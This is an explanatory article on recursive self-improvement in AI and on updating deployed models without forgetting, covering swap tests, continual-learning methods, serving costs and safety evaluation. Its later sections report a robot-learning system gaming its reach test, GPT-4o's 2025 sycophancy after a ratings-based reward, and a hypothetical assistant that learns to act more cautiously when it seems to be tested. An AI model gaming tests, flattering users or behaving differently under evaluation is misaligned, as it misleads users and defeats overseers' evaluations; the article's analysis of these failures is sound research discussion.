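The result was one point below the best human entry and ranked eighth of about 4,000. In the third round, agents raised the internal score on equation puzzles from about 0.65 to as high as 0.82, but the leaderboard score barely moved. When they gave these puzzles less weight, the internal score on them fell but the leaderboard score did not. The system concluded that the internal test had become misleading and stopped asking for higher scores on it. Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery about how to do the research, since the system revised its measure of progress. But they had instructed it from the start to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch the gap between the two scores.

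The system used the leaderboard score after every round to choose what to do next, so some of the gain could come from fitting the leaderboard, even though Shi and colleagues call the score "held-out". The campaign ran only once, and the gains shrank from 0.02 in each of the first two rounds to 0.01 in each of the last two. The team also ran the system on models of 120 and 550 billion parameters, but had no human results for comparison.

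The trained puzzle-solving model also did not join the agents that ran the research, so the improver did not benefit from its gains. No round continued training an earlier round's model. An earlier design had let specialised agents build on one another's unfinished work, but uncontrolled differences accumulated until nobody could tell which change had helped. Starting afresh solved that problem, but it meant that only the search policy and a log of discoveries could improve from one round to the next.

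Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, said in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that such experiments are not a credible route to recursive self-improvement. He argues that a system would also have to improve its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. A-Evolve-Training automates some training research, so the first requirement looks closer to being met than he implies. His hardware requirement is too strict, because the growth model allows acceleration on a fixed stock of chips, at least in theory. The need for reliable tests is a better objection, as A-Evolve-Training's third round shows.

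*Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) describes an Alibaba system of the same name that changes only a store of instructions, reusable skills and memories, leaving the language model and the harness fixed. The system first reads a subject's documents and practises on tasks it has made from them. Copies of the model then attempt training tasks, while other copies diagnose the failures and edit the instructions and skills. These copies retest each edit on the tasks it should fix and on a sample of tasks the system already passes, and keep the edit only if it fixes failures without causing new ones. Finally, the system merges edits from many copies and records lessons about how the learning went.

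On a test of legal work, the share of unseen tasks that passed every check rose from 30 to 55 per cent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 35 to 46 per cent with Qwen3.8-Flash, although neither model's parameters changed. These scores measure the system's legal answers, so they could be just as high even if its lessons about how to learn were useless. One could test those lessons by running the learning procedure on a new subject, once with them and once without.

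| System | What it changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | the improver's code | the language model |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | the coding agent's own code | the language model |
| A-Evolve-Training | the search policy and, within each round, the training recipe | the starting model and code, and the rules for revising the policy |
| Recursa | instructions, skills and memory | the language model and the harness |

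### Giving two improvers the same start

If a system gains 5 points in its first round and 8 in its second, its improver may have got better, but the first round may also have made the system easier to improve. Gains can also shrink near the top of a test even while the improver is getting better.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng express the problem with a function g(s, I), the average gain when improver I works on system s with a fixed budget. The improver has got better, at least for system s, if

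g(s, later improver) > g(s, earlier improver)

An ordinary run doesn't compare different improvers on the same system, because it pairs the first improver with the first system, the second improver with the second system, and so on. In one paper's example, systems A and B both score zero, but any improver would add 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B. If the earlier improver worked on A and the later one on B, the later one would look eight times as good even if the two were identical. More runs of the same kind would not reveal this mistake, and choosing systems with equal scores would not prevent it, since A and B both score zero.

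The remedy is a swap test, in which researchers save the original improver and the improved one, then give each a copy of the same system to improve and the same budget. They then score the two resulting systems on tasks that were not used to develop either improver or to choose which version to keep.

The tasks need to be new because an improver can retain answers from earlier ones. A-Evolve-Training's later search policies include a list of settings that had worked, so they would probably beat the first policy on the same puzzles even if the system had learned nothing about how to search. Testing on a new competition would reduce that advantage.

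Unseen tasks also help distinguish real gains from luck. Suppose a system tries 99 changes, none of which helps, and keeps each one that beats the best score so far on a noisy test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that, if the noise in each score is independent, the system will accept 4.2 of these changes on average. With normally distributed noise, its best score will rise by about 2.5 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the system appears to gain about 5 points without improving. New tasks remove this false gain, but they don't help if the judge that scores them has the same biases as the judge that guided the changes.

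MetaRSI, a 2026 system, provides a good example of a swap test. Its developers made two copies of one released system and improved one with the original improver and the other with an updated improver, using the same budget and sealed test data. The original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. A similar test of another system, AIDE², found only a small difference. Its developers took an agent that the system had discovered and one that people had designed, and ran each three times from the same start. The final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, and the developers called the result inconclusive.

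One successful swap shows that an improver got better once. Testing for compounding requires repeating the swap over several rounds, with each new improver starting from the same original system. MetaRSI's updated improver added 2.3 points more than its predecessor. As an invented example, if the next two improvers added 8.4 and 8.9 points, each increase over the previous improver would be about half the last, and progress would level off. If they instead added 10.6 and 15.5 points, each improver would add almost 1.5 times as much as the one before, and the gains would be compounding. A single comparison can't distinguish these cases because both start with the same 2.3-point increase.

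Equal budgets in the test also leave out the chip time used to make the better improver. If making it took 300 days of chip time and it saves 10 days on each use, it takes 30 uses to recover that time. An improver that wins every swap test could still slow a laboratory down if each new version took more chip time to find than it saved.

### How many published claims pass the test

Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched arXiv, an online archive of research papers, for titles and abstracts containing "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. They found 173 papers posted by 17 October 2026, 106 of them since the start of September. Of these, 90 ran an improving system and called it recursive self-improvement, and 26 claimed that the improver itself had got better.

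| Comparison behind the claim of a better improver | Studies |
|---|---|
| Earlier and later improvers, same start, equal budgets | 4 |
| Earlier and later improvers, same start, budgets not stated to be equal | 3 |
| A full run with a changing improver against one with a fixed improver | 7 |
| Some other comparison | 9 |
| None | 3 |

Only 4 of the 26 ran the swap test with equal budgets. The later improver did better in MetaRSI, Sivia and MASS, while STOP had mixed results across models. MASS should count for less because its gains were scored by model judges, one of which also generated the system's practice tasks, and its results were flat on two benchmarks that check the output by running it.

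Seven of the 26 studies compared a changing improver with a fixed one, as did the Darwin Gödel Machine, which is outside this group. This comparison shows whether letting the improver change helps over a whole run. But the two runs soon produce different systems, so it can't show which improver would do better from the same start.

The audit did not count tests repeated over several rounds. Two of the studies it lists with unstated budgets come closest to such a test. One applied improvers from three successive iterations to the same starting model, and RSIFlow applied improvers from its starting point and four later rounds to the same starting agent. In both, the evolved improvers did better, but because the budgets are unstated, the later improvers may simply have used more computing power.

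The count of four is uncertain. Two independent readings agreed on the type of improver comparison in 81 per cent of cases, and half of the disagreements about whether a comparison was fair concerned only whether the budgets were equal. The search also missed work that doesn't use the phrase and anything laboratories keep private. An improver that wasn't tested may still have improved. But even if all seven same-start comparisons counted, nearly three-quarters of the claims would lack the evidence they need.

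Repeated runs are rare as well. Of the 90 studies, 22 per cent ran the whole loop at least twice and checked each result outside the loop. In a random sample that people coded independently, the share was 14 per cent. The expense of training runs explains the shortage, but without repeated runs a reader can't tell a reliable method from a lucky run.

Some studies contain evidence against compounding in their own systems. ECG-RSI, which trains models to read heart recordings, cut its error rate on the data guiding it from 39.6 to 21.3 per cent in three rounds, but its successive gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.1 points to 3.0 and then 0.4. A robot-learning system spent 123 rounds accepting changes that passed its tests, but it never completed its target task. Its test for reaching an object used a spherical boundary, and the robot learned to stop exactly on it.

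A September 2026 survey by Hao Wu and colleagues similarly concludes that systems have improved how they produce later updates "in limited settings", but have not shown reliably accelerating self-improvement. The swap tests support the first conclusion. To check the second, researchers would need to publish the longer series of tests that could show acceleration.

### The proposed introspection threshold

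Some researchers have instead tried to predict which systems could keep improving. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose a similar threshold for AI. They conjecture that a system can keep improving itself without human help only if it can introspect, meaning simulate its own operation from an adequate description of itself.

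Zhang, Yuan and Zhang start from a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene. For any computable rule f that turns one program into another, some program e behaves exactly as f(e) does. If the rule is "simulate this program for T steps, score the result and write a modified version", the theorem guarantees that some program does all this to its own code. Its output can be another program of the same kind, which gives a sequence of self-modifying programs. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the modifications help, and Zhang, Yuan and Zhang prove that no general procedure can decide whether a modification is an improvement.

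No one has directly tested the conjecture. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang review experiments on what language models know about themselves and find only "quasi-introspection" (partial and unreliable self-knowledge). Studies disagree even on whether models have special access to their own workings. Binder and colleagues found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour could. Another team tested 21 models on judgements about language and found no such advantage.

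Even if the conjecture is right about self-contained programs, it may not apply to the way people develop AI. A language model can't read billions of its own parameters in one prompt, but its developer has them all stored and can run copies to see what a change does. Experiments can therefore replace self-simulation. In A-Evolve-Training, for example, agents improved a recipe over four rounds by training models and measuring them. Four rounds are too few to refute a claim about indefinite improvement. A better test would give otherwise identical systems different amounts of access to their own code and to trial copies of themselves, then compare how well their improvers perform from the same starting point over many rounds. If the conjecture is right, the systems with little access should stop producing better improvers sooner.

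## How to update a trained model without losing old skills

Most of the self-improving systems described so far either don't change the language model's parameters or start each round of training from the same model. A model that kept learning while people used it would have to build each update on the last, and any update could cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills. This risk is the first reason developers freeze models at release. If each update erased as much skill as it added, the model's improvements could not accumulate, let alone compound.

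### Forgetting in a model with two parameters

The problem already appears in a model that has only two weights:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Task A is to return 2 for the input (1, 1), and the weights (1, 1) solve it. Task B is to return 0 for the input (1, 0), where the model currently returns 1. Training on B alone lowers w₁ until the error disappears. It never changes w₂, because x₂ is 0 in this task, which makes the slope for w₂ zero. The weights end at (0, 1), which solves B, but the model now returns 1 for A instead of 2.

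This loss was avoidable, since the weights (0, 2) solve both tasks. B's gradient contains no information about A, so training on B alone did not raise w₂. When training also includes A's example, B's error pushes w₁ down, A's error pushes w₂ up to compensate, and the weights settle at (0, 2). Finishing with training on A alone would instead raise both weights equally, from (0, 1) to (0.5, 1.5), which repairs A but makes the model return 0.5 for B.

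Sometimes no setting of a model's weights can solve every task. If task C is to return 1 for the input (0, 1), then w₂ must be 1, and no pair of weights solves all three tasks. With a third parameter, multiplied by x₁x₂, the weights (0, 1, 1) would solve all three. Forgetting can therefore come from a poor training procedure or from having too few parameters.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen identified in 1989 that neural networks can lose old skills when trained on new ones, as *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* recounts. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues later demonstrated the problem in modern deep networks. It occurs in large models for the same reason, which is that many skills share the same parameters.

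### What each remedy costs

Replay, the remedy in the example, mixes old data into the new training. It works well but requires the developer to keep the old data, which privacy rules or storage limits may prevent. It also takes more computing power as the old data accumulates. A model that trains on 20 equal batches in turn, and replays every earlier batch in full each time, processes 210 batches instead of 20.

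Replaying a small sample of old data during an update is often enough to preserve old skills. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* describes a standard recipe for further pretraining, which raises the learning rate again, lowers it gradually and replays a small fraction of the earlier text. Adam Ibrahim and colleagues found that this matched retraining on all the old and new data, in models of up to 10 billion parameters. On Apple's TiC-LM benchmark, built from 114 snapshots of the web, a good schedule can match the loss of full retraining with a half to a third of the computing power. So forgetting doesn't prevent a developer who has the old data from updating a model between releases, although a rare skill can get worse without much change in the average loss.

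Penalties avoid the need for old data by discouraging changes to important parameters. The best-known method, elastic weight consolidation, adds this term to the loss on the new task:

(c/2) · Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is a parameter's value after the old task, Fᵢ measures how sharply the old task's error rises when that parameter moves, and c sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, if the loss is half the squared error, F is (1, 1). With c = 1, the total loss is

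½w₁² + ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 1)²

which is lowest at (0.5, 1). The model then returns 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, so it is half wrong on each. Raising c to 3 shrinks the error on A to 0.25 but increases the error on B to 0.75. The penalty misses (0, 2) because it treats each parameter separately, and so discourages raising w₂ even when this would exactly compensate for lowering w₁. It also requires two extra stored numbers for every parameter.

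A better method would move the weights only in directions that leave A's answer unchanged. Lowering w₁ and raising w₂ by the same amount does this, and takes the weights straight from (1, 1) to (0, 2). AlphaEdit, a method for changing single facts in a language model, uses a similar idea. It makes long series of edits much more reliable, but other facts that follow from an edit may still not change. Each protected task also leaves fewer directions for later updates, and the two-weight model has none left after A and B.

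Another approach is to freeze the existing parameters and add new ones for each task. Progressive Networks, a 2016 design, adds a whole new column of layers each time, which eliminates forgetting but makes the model keep growing. The system must also know which task it faces to use the right parameters.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) add far fewer parameters. A typical matrix in a language model might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million parameters. LoRA freezes this matrix, trains two thin ones and adds their product to it. With a rank of 16, the thin matrices have 131,072 parameters in total, less than 1 per cent as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, but keeping a separate adapter for each user takes extra storage and computation. A small adapter can also hold only a limited amount of new knowledge, and merging successive adapters into the main parameters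 allows them to interfere again.

### Losing the ability to learn

A model may keep its old skills and still become worse at learning new ones. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues described this problem, called loss of plasticity, in *Nature* in 2024. Suppose a fresh network reaches 80 per cent on a new task, while one that has already learned 50 tasks reaches only 60 per cent with the same training. The second network has lost plasticity, even if it still does all 50 old tasks perfectly. One possible cause is that some units come to output zero for every input. Their gradients are then zero too, so further training can't make them active again. Replaying old data protects old skills but doesn't necessarily restore the ability to learn new ones.

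Pretraining affects how well a model can learn later. *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments from Harvard's Kempner Institute on weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each update. The researchers pretrained models of several families and sizes with different amounts of decay, then fine-tuned them on six sets of reasoning tasks. Models with stronger decay learned more from the fine-tuning, and values above the usual 0.1 sometimes worked better. Some models that were worse at predicting text after pretraining were better at the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

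A developer who picks the checkpoint with the lowest pretraining loss may therefore pick a poor starting point for later updates. But these experiments tested only one further stage of training, so they don't show that stronger decay would preserve plasticity through hundreds of updates. Han and colleagues also leave open how the benefit changes in much larger models.

### Knowledge that is still there

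A model's score can fall even when it still has the knowledge. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a new model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and then taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 updates, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent.

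To find out what had survived, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained each checkpoint on questions about half of the first group. They then tested it on the other half, whose answers the retraining had not supplied. Accuracy was nearly 100 per cent for checkpoints from the first 150 updates and still 96 per cent at the end of the new training, so almost all the knowledge was still in the parameters. They conclude that the model had lost its "task alignment", the ability to apply what it knew to the old task.

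The early damage depended heavily on the layers nearest the input. Freezing these layers raised accuracy on old tasks from 11 to 44 per cent, while the other remedies that used no stored data reached at most 22 per cent. Even then, more than half of the old answers were wrong. An answer that the model could give only after retraining doesn't help a user, but it matters to a developer, who may be able to repair the model with far less data than it took to teach it.

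### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Huan and colleagues found that RL on mathematics did less damage than imitating a larger model, but their comparison didn't show whether the difference came from RL itself or from learning from the model's own answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) separated these two explanations in *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. For each task, they ran RL and supervised fine-tuning with many settings to compare versions that were equally good at the new task. RL left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially. In mathematics, even a small gain from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in those scores.

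On the science questions, training the model only on its own correct answers, without penalising the wrong ones, caused about as little forgetting as full RL. A method that used both good and bad answers from outside the model caused about as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning. Forgetting therefore depended more on where the answers came from than on whether the method used wrong ones.

Suppose, for example, that a question has two acceptable answers, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, with the remaining 0.6 on wrong answers. Training on only the model's own correct attempts raises these to 0.75 and 0.25, which keeps their 3-to-1 ratio. Training on worked examples that always use the second answer changes them to 0 and 1. Both resulting models always answer correctly, but the KL divergence from the original model is 0.92 in the first case and 2.30 in the second.

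Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot of its old tasks. In a small image-recognition network, it accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34 to 58 per cent for measures of how far the parameters had moved. In the language models, it accounted for 71 per cent. They also built training labels that let the image network solve the new task with the smallest possible divergence. The network forgot even less when fine-tuned on these labels than when trained with RL, so RL's advantage comes from staying close to the original model.

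This gives developers a warning sign they can measure without testing every old skill. But the experiments trained fairly small models on one new task at a time, and many small shifts could add up to a large one. RL also can't teach a fact that never appears in the model's attempts, so new facts have to come from outside the model.

Some evidence suggests that the advantage holds over a series of tasks. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that robot models trained by RL on one task after another forgot little and stayed able to learn. Removing any one of several factors, including the large pretrained model, brought catastrophic forgetting back. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) cites studies of language models in which pretraining reduced forgetting but did not eliminate it.

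### A model that writes its own lessons

SEAL, a system from MIT, is among the closest attempts at a language model that updates itself. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model read a passage and list its implications. A training program then fine-tuned an adapter on the list, and the updated model answered questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning rewarded the lists that led to the best answers, so the model learned to write better training material for itself.

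| Training material | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| Passage and the model's own implications, before RL | 39.7% |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| Implications written after RL (SEAL) | 47.0% |

The model got better at producing its own updates, which is a small example of a system getting better at improving itself. After two rounds of RL, its training material worked better than GPT-4.1's, but further rounds brought diminishing returns. Each round also took 750 trial updates and about six hours on two chips to learn from only 50 passages.

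These scores come from updating a fresh copy for each passage. When Zweiger and colleagues instead made eight updates in a row to the same model, its scores on earlier passages gradually fell but didn't collapse. The system had no protection against forgetting. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that tests each proposed edit, then rejects it or reduces its size if it would cause too much forgetting. Zweiger called fully deployed self-adapting models "still far off" in MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*.

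### What happens after more updates

How well a model remembers an old fact can depend more on how later facts are worded than on how the old one was. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model 20 invented facts, merging each update into the parameters before starting the next. One fact was that an imaginary metal, Zorvathine, melts when cooled below −10 °C. One version of the training repeated each fact in two fixed formats, while the other used 24 varied examples, such as rewordings, questions and consequences. After the 20th fact, the model correctly answered 1 per cent of questions about the first 19 if trained with repetition, and 46 per cent if trained with varied examples.

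They then taught the model one fact followed by ten others, and varied the two parts separately. The table gives the share of questions about the first fact that the model still answered correctly:

| Training for the ten later facts | First fact taught by repetition | First fact taught by varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| Varied examples | 47.8% | 44.2% |

Teaching the first fact more thoroughly made no clear difference. Narrow training on later facts caused the loss, which fits the evidence that new training can make old knowledge inaccessible. In 54 cases where the model failed every question about a fact, it still kept a median of 69 per cent of the log-probability that training had added to a statement of that fact.

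Other remedies helped less. Training the model on its own answers, guided by a copy that could see the fact, kept 27 to 31 per cent. Training it on answers the guiding copy had written in advance kept 13 per cent, so learning from its own answers helped here too, though less than varied examples did. Keeping successive adapters from using overlapping directions changed accuracy on the harder questions from 44.4 to 46.7 per cent, too small a difference to establish a benefit.

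Even the best result is poor compared with writing the fact into the prompt, which let the unchanged model answer 91 per cent of questions correctly, although under more lenient marking. For a small number of facts, putting them in the prompt of a frozen model is still much more reliable than training the model on them.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) tests larger updates by teaching a model four sets of 500 facts in a row. Its method confines changes to a limited space so that the released model file stays the same. After the fourth set, the model kept 31 per cent of its recall of the first. Each update left 82.5 per cent as much room for further learning as the one before. The total room is therefore finite, like the sum of the fading gains in the earlier example, and the first twelve updates use up 90 per cent of it. *In-Cell Learning* puts the lifetime total at the equivalent of just under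 three first tasks, unless some further step consolidates what the model has learned. The exact limit is specific to this method, and a method without the restricted space may have much more room. Still, anyone proposing to update a model indefinitely should measure whether the room is shrinking.

### Giving new knowledge its own place

Sparse memory fine-tuning tries to avoid interference by changing very few parameters. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a lookup into a million memory slots, of which each token uses only a few. For each batch of new text, their method scores every slot:

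score = slot's share of the batch's memory use × ln((N + 1) / (n + 1))

N is the number of reference batches of ordinary text, and n is the number of those that use the slot. With 1,000 reference batches, a slot that all of them use scores zero, however often the new text uses it. If only nine use it, the logarithm is 4.6. When teaching single facts, the method updates the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else, so it mostly avoids parameters that other knowledge depends on.

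After the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, its score on NaturalQuestions, a separate test of general knowledge, fell by 11 per cent. Ordinary models that learned the same facts lost 71 per cent with LoRA and 89 per cent when training changed all the parameters. The sparse method used a different optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into parameter changes, but it still caused less forgetting when all three methods used the same one. The low starting score is a better reason for caution. The ordinary model scored only about 0.14 out of 1 on NaturalQuestions before learning the facts, so the test covers little that such a small model could do well.

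Lin and colleagues also trained the model on a stream of 1,824 document extracts, with similar results. They acknowledge that looking facts up in a database already works well for such tasks, and that they haven't tested skills such as coding, where lookup is less useful. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that are already pretrained, which would let developers use the method on an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. It also reports little forgetting, whereas ordinary fine-tuning severely damaged the model's ability to do school mathematics.

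*Nested Learning* (2025), by Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google, separates knowledge by how quickly it changes. In a standard language model, attention adapts to every token in the prompt but keeps nothing afterwards, while the parameters stay fixed during use. The researchers' Hope design adds blocks of parameters that update at intermediate rates. For example, one block might update every 500 tokens and another every 50,000. The fast block can absorb a new document while the slow one preserves older material. Developers can start these blocks from an existing model's parameters, and a learning rate near zero keeps them close to those starting values.

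Hope was more accurate than the other methods tried, including putting examples in the prompt, on three text-classification tests that introduced new categories in sequence. An adapted Llama 3 model also learned two rarely spoken languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With three update speeds, it did nearly as well as when it learned only one language. The design appears to reduce interference, but two languages are a very short sequence compared with months of learning from users.

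### What a retention test must include

Small losses are easy to miss in a short test. If each update destroys 1 per cent of what remains of an old skill, the model keeps 92 per cent of it after eight updates but only 37 per cent after 100. A retention test should therefore run for about as many updates as the developer expects to make, and retest every earlier lesson along the way. It should repeat the sequence in several orders, because a skill may survive one kind of later training but not another. The lessons should also vary in subject and style. *In-Cell Learning* drew all four of its sets from one generator, so its results can't show what happens when a model moves from medical facts to programming, for example.

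The questions must require the model to use what it learned. O'Neill and colleagues ask the model to recall a fact, recognise it in other words, apply it, combine it with other knowledge and contrast it with what is normally true. A model that has memorised the sentence about Zorvathine may still fail to work out that a Zorvathine vessel would melt if filled with liquid nitrogen. After one lesson by repetition, accuracy was 26 to 28 points higher when the marking accepted any statement of the relevant fact than when it required the right conclusion, so a test of recall alone would have hidden most of this weakness. With varied examples, the difference was only 3 to 4 points.

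Tests should cover old skills just as broadly, including some that nobody expects the update to affect. If a score falls, brief retraining on separate examples can show whether the knowledge is gone or merely inaccessible. The developer should report the scores from before and after this retraining, since users experience only the model's performance before it.

The developer should also compare the updated model with two others. A model retrained on all the old and new data shows how much of the loss was avoidable, and the frozen model with the new information in its prompt shows whether changing the parameters was worthwhile. To detect a loss of plasticity, the developer can teach the latest lesson to a fresh copy of the original model and see whether it learns better than the updated one. The report should state how much stored data and computing power each method used.

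If a model kept every old skill, its gains would add up, but they wouldn't necessarily compound. To check for compounding, the test should also record how much training the model needs to reach the same score on each new lesson. If that amount keeps falling across comparable lessons, the model is getting better at learning.

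## How to decide whether a deployed model's parameters should change

Even if researchers solved forgetting, developers would still have reasons to freeze the models they release. A chip can read only so many bytes a second, which limits how many different models it can run at once. Private copies cost money, and so does finding out whether a model's answers were right. Developers also choose to stop changing a model once they have tested it, so that their safety tests still apply to the model people use.

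The argument for letting a model learn after deployment is that written notes can't teach it everything. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* compares frozen models to a line of saxophone students who have never played, each of whom reads the previous student's notes and then tries to play without any practice. The comparison may be too harsh, since Alibaba's Recursa nearly doubled one model's pass rate on legal tasks by editing written instructions and skills alone. But the comparison still suggests, as a first rule, that a developer should change the parameters only to teach something that notes in the prompt can't.

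### The price of a private copy

To produce each token, a server's chips have to read the model's parameters from memory. With few users, this takes longer than the arithmetic, so memory speed is a better predictor of how fast a model generates text than computing speed, according to the data and AI company Databricks. Batching reduces the reading needed per request because the server groups many users' requests, reads each parameter once and applies it to all of them.

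Suppose a model has a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, which takes 1 terabyte (TB) of memory. The engineering notes in *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026) put the memory of a chip in NVIDIA's Rubin generation at 288 gigabytes (GB), and the economical batch for a rack of chips at about 2,000 requests. A rack of 72 such chips has 20.7 TB of memory, enough for at most 20 copies of the model. If every user had a private copy, the rack could serve only 20 users at a time instead of about 2,000, so each answer would cost roughly a hundred times as much. The ratio would be lower for a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, because a private copy would run faster, but it would still take up as much memory.

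Batches can't grow forever because each conversation needs its own cache of intermediate results, as the Belgian research centre imec explains in *What is your GPU waiting for?*, and these caches share limited memory. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) notes that hundreds or even thousands of requests can share one chip if the model is small, but that beyond some point extra requests add little output and increase delay.

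Training takes far more memory than serving. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for every parameter. *ZeRO* (2019) counts 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the parameter itself, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter and 8 for the two averages. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same count. The trillion-parameter model therefore needs about 16 TB during training, plus memory for the intermediate results for the text it trains on.

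Low-rank adapters shrink these numbers. A matrix with 8,192 rows and columns has 67.1 million parameters, and a rank-16 adapter for it has 262,144, or 0.39 per cent as many. If the same ratio held across the whole model, the comparison would be:

| | One user | A million users | Memory to train one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full private copy | 1 TB | 1 exabyte (a million TB) | 16 TB |
| Rank-16 adapter | 3.9 GB | 3,900 TB | 62.5 GB, plus the shared frozen model |

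The adapter saves much more memory than arithmetic, because each training step still has to run through every layer of the large model.

Adapters also let users share most of the serving work. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* notes that a single server can hold many adapters and answer their users at the same time. The server can multiply by the original matrix for a whole batch of users together. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) points out that the multiplications by the adapters' thin matrices can't join the same batched operation, because they differ from user to user. *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system that batches the shared multiplication and uses specially written code for the adapters. The system avoids merging adapters into the model, since each merged adapter would create another full copy.

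At this size, however, 256 adapters contain as many numbers as the model. A batch of 2,000 users, each with a personal adapter, would make the chips read almost eight times as much adapter data as shared model data. Developers could use lower ranks or adapt fewer matrices, but each adapter would then learn less.

All these serving costs come from giving users different parameters. A new checkpoint shared by everyone costs no more to run than the old one. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) reports that the coding company Cursor updates its Tab model several times a day. Serving costs therefore explain why a model doesn't learn separately from each user, but not why a shared model should stay fixed for months.

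### What users' reactions can teach

Updating a shared model from everyone's conversations would require a way to tell which of its answers were good, and ordinary use rarely provides one. Someone who asks about a rash and gets a confident wrong answer may thank the model and leave. A follow-up question may mean that the user doubts the answer or only wants more detail. Ratings help a little, but users can judge an answer's tone more easily than its truth, especially when they asked because they didn't know. A developer can pay doctors or programmers to check a sample of answers, which gives a better signal for a small part of the traffic.

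A weak signal can also do harm. Suppose a developer scores answers by adding a quality rating to w times the users' approval. A frank answer gets 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. With w = 0.25, the frank answer scores higher, 0.925 to 0.825. With w = 1, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.5 to 1.3, and every update makes flattery more likely. This happens whenever w is above 0.5, even if nobody decided to reward flattery.

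Something similar probably happened to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that an update made the model validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including some to memory and to the freshness of the data, had each looked beneficial separately but had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account reports an experiment that separates the causes, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

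The tests before release had also failed to catch the model's sycophancy. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead. The user trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had also used in training. Behaviour that the training had exaggerated was therefore likely to score well in the trial, much as a model's errors tend to get past its own review.

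This was a batch update to a model that didn't learn during use, so freezing offers no protection against bad feedback, but it did make the mistake reversible. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. The problem was clear by Sunday, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. If GPT-4o had been learning continuously, OpenAI would have had no single faulty update to withdraw.

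### How long a safety test stays valid

Fazl Barez argues for freezing parameters from a tester's perspective in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026). When a government institute tests model M, its report is useful because people then use M. If the model learns from its users, they will soon be using M′ and later M″, but the report will still describe M.

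Barez describes three ways a hypothetical coding assistant could drift without anyone attacking it. It could learn how to exploit software flaws from security researchers with honest aims. It could learn to behave more cautiously in conversations that resemble tests. And it could learn to give in when people object to a refusal, because most of them have a legitimate reason for asking and are pleased to get an answer. Measuring user satisfaction wouldn't identify the people without a legitimate reason, because a criminal would also be satisfied with working malware.

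Barez warns that a model tested continuously could learn from the tests. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, suggest switching off learning during each test, which removes that difficulty. They still consider it infeasible to test every change in a system that adapts often and separately for each user. Testing a million personal models on only 330 harmful requests each would take 330 million answers per round.

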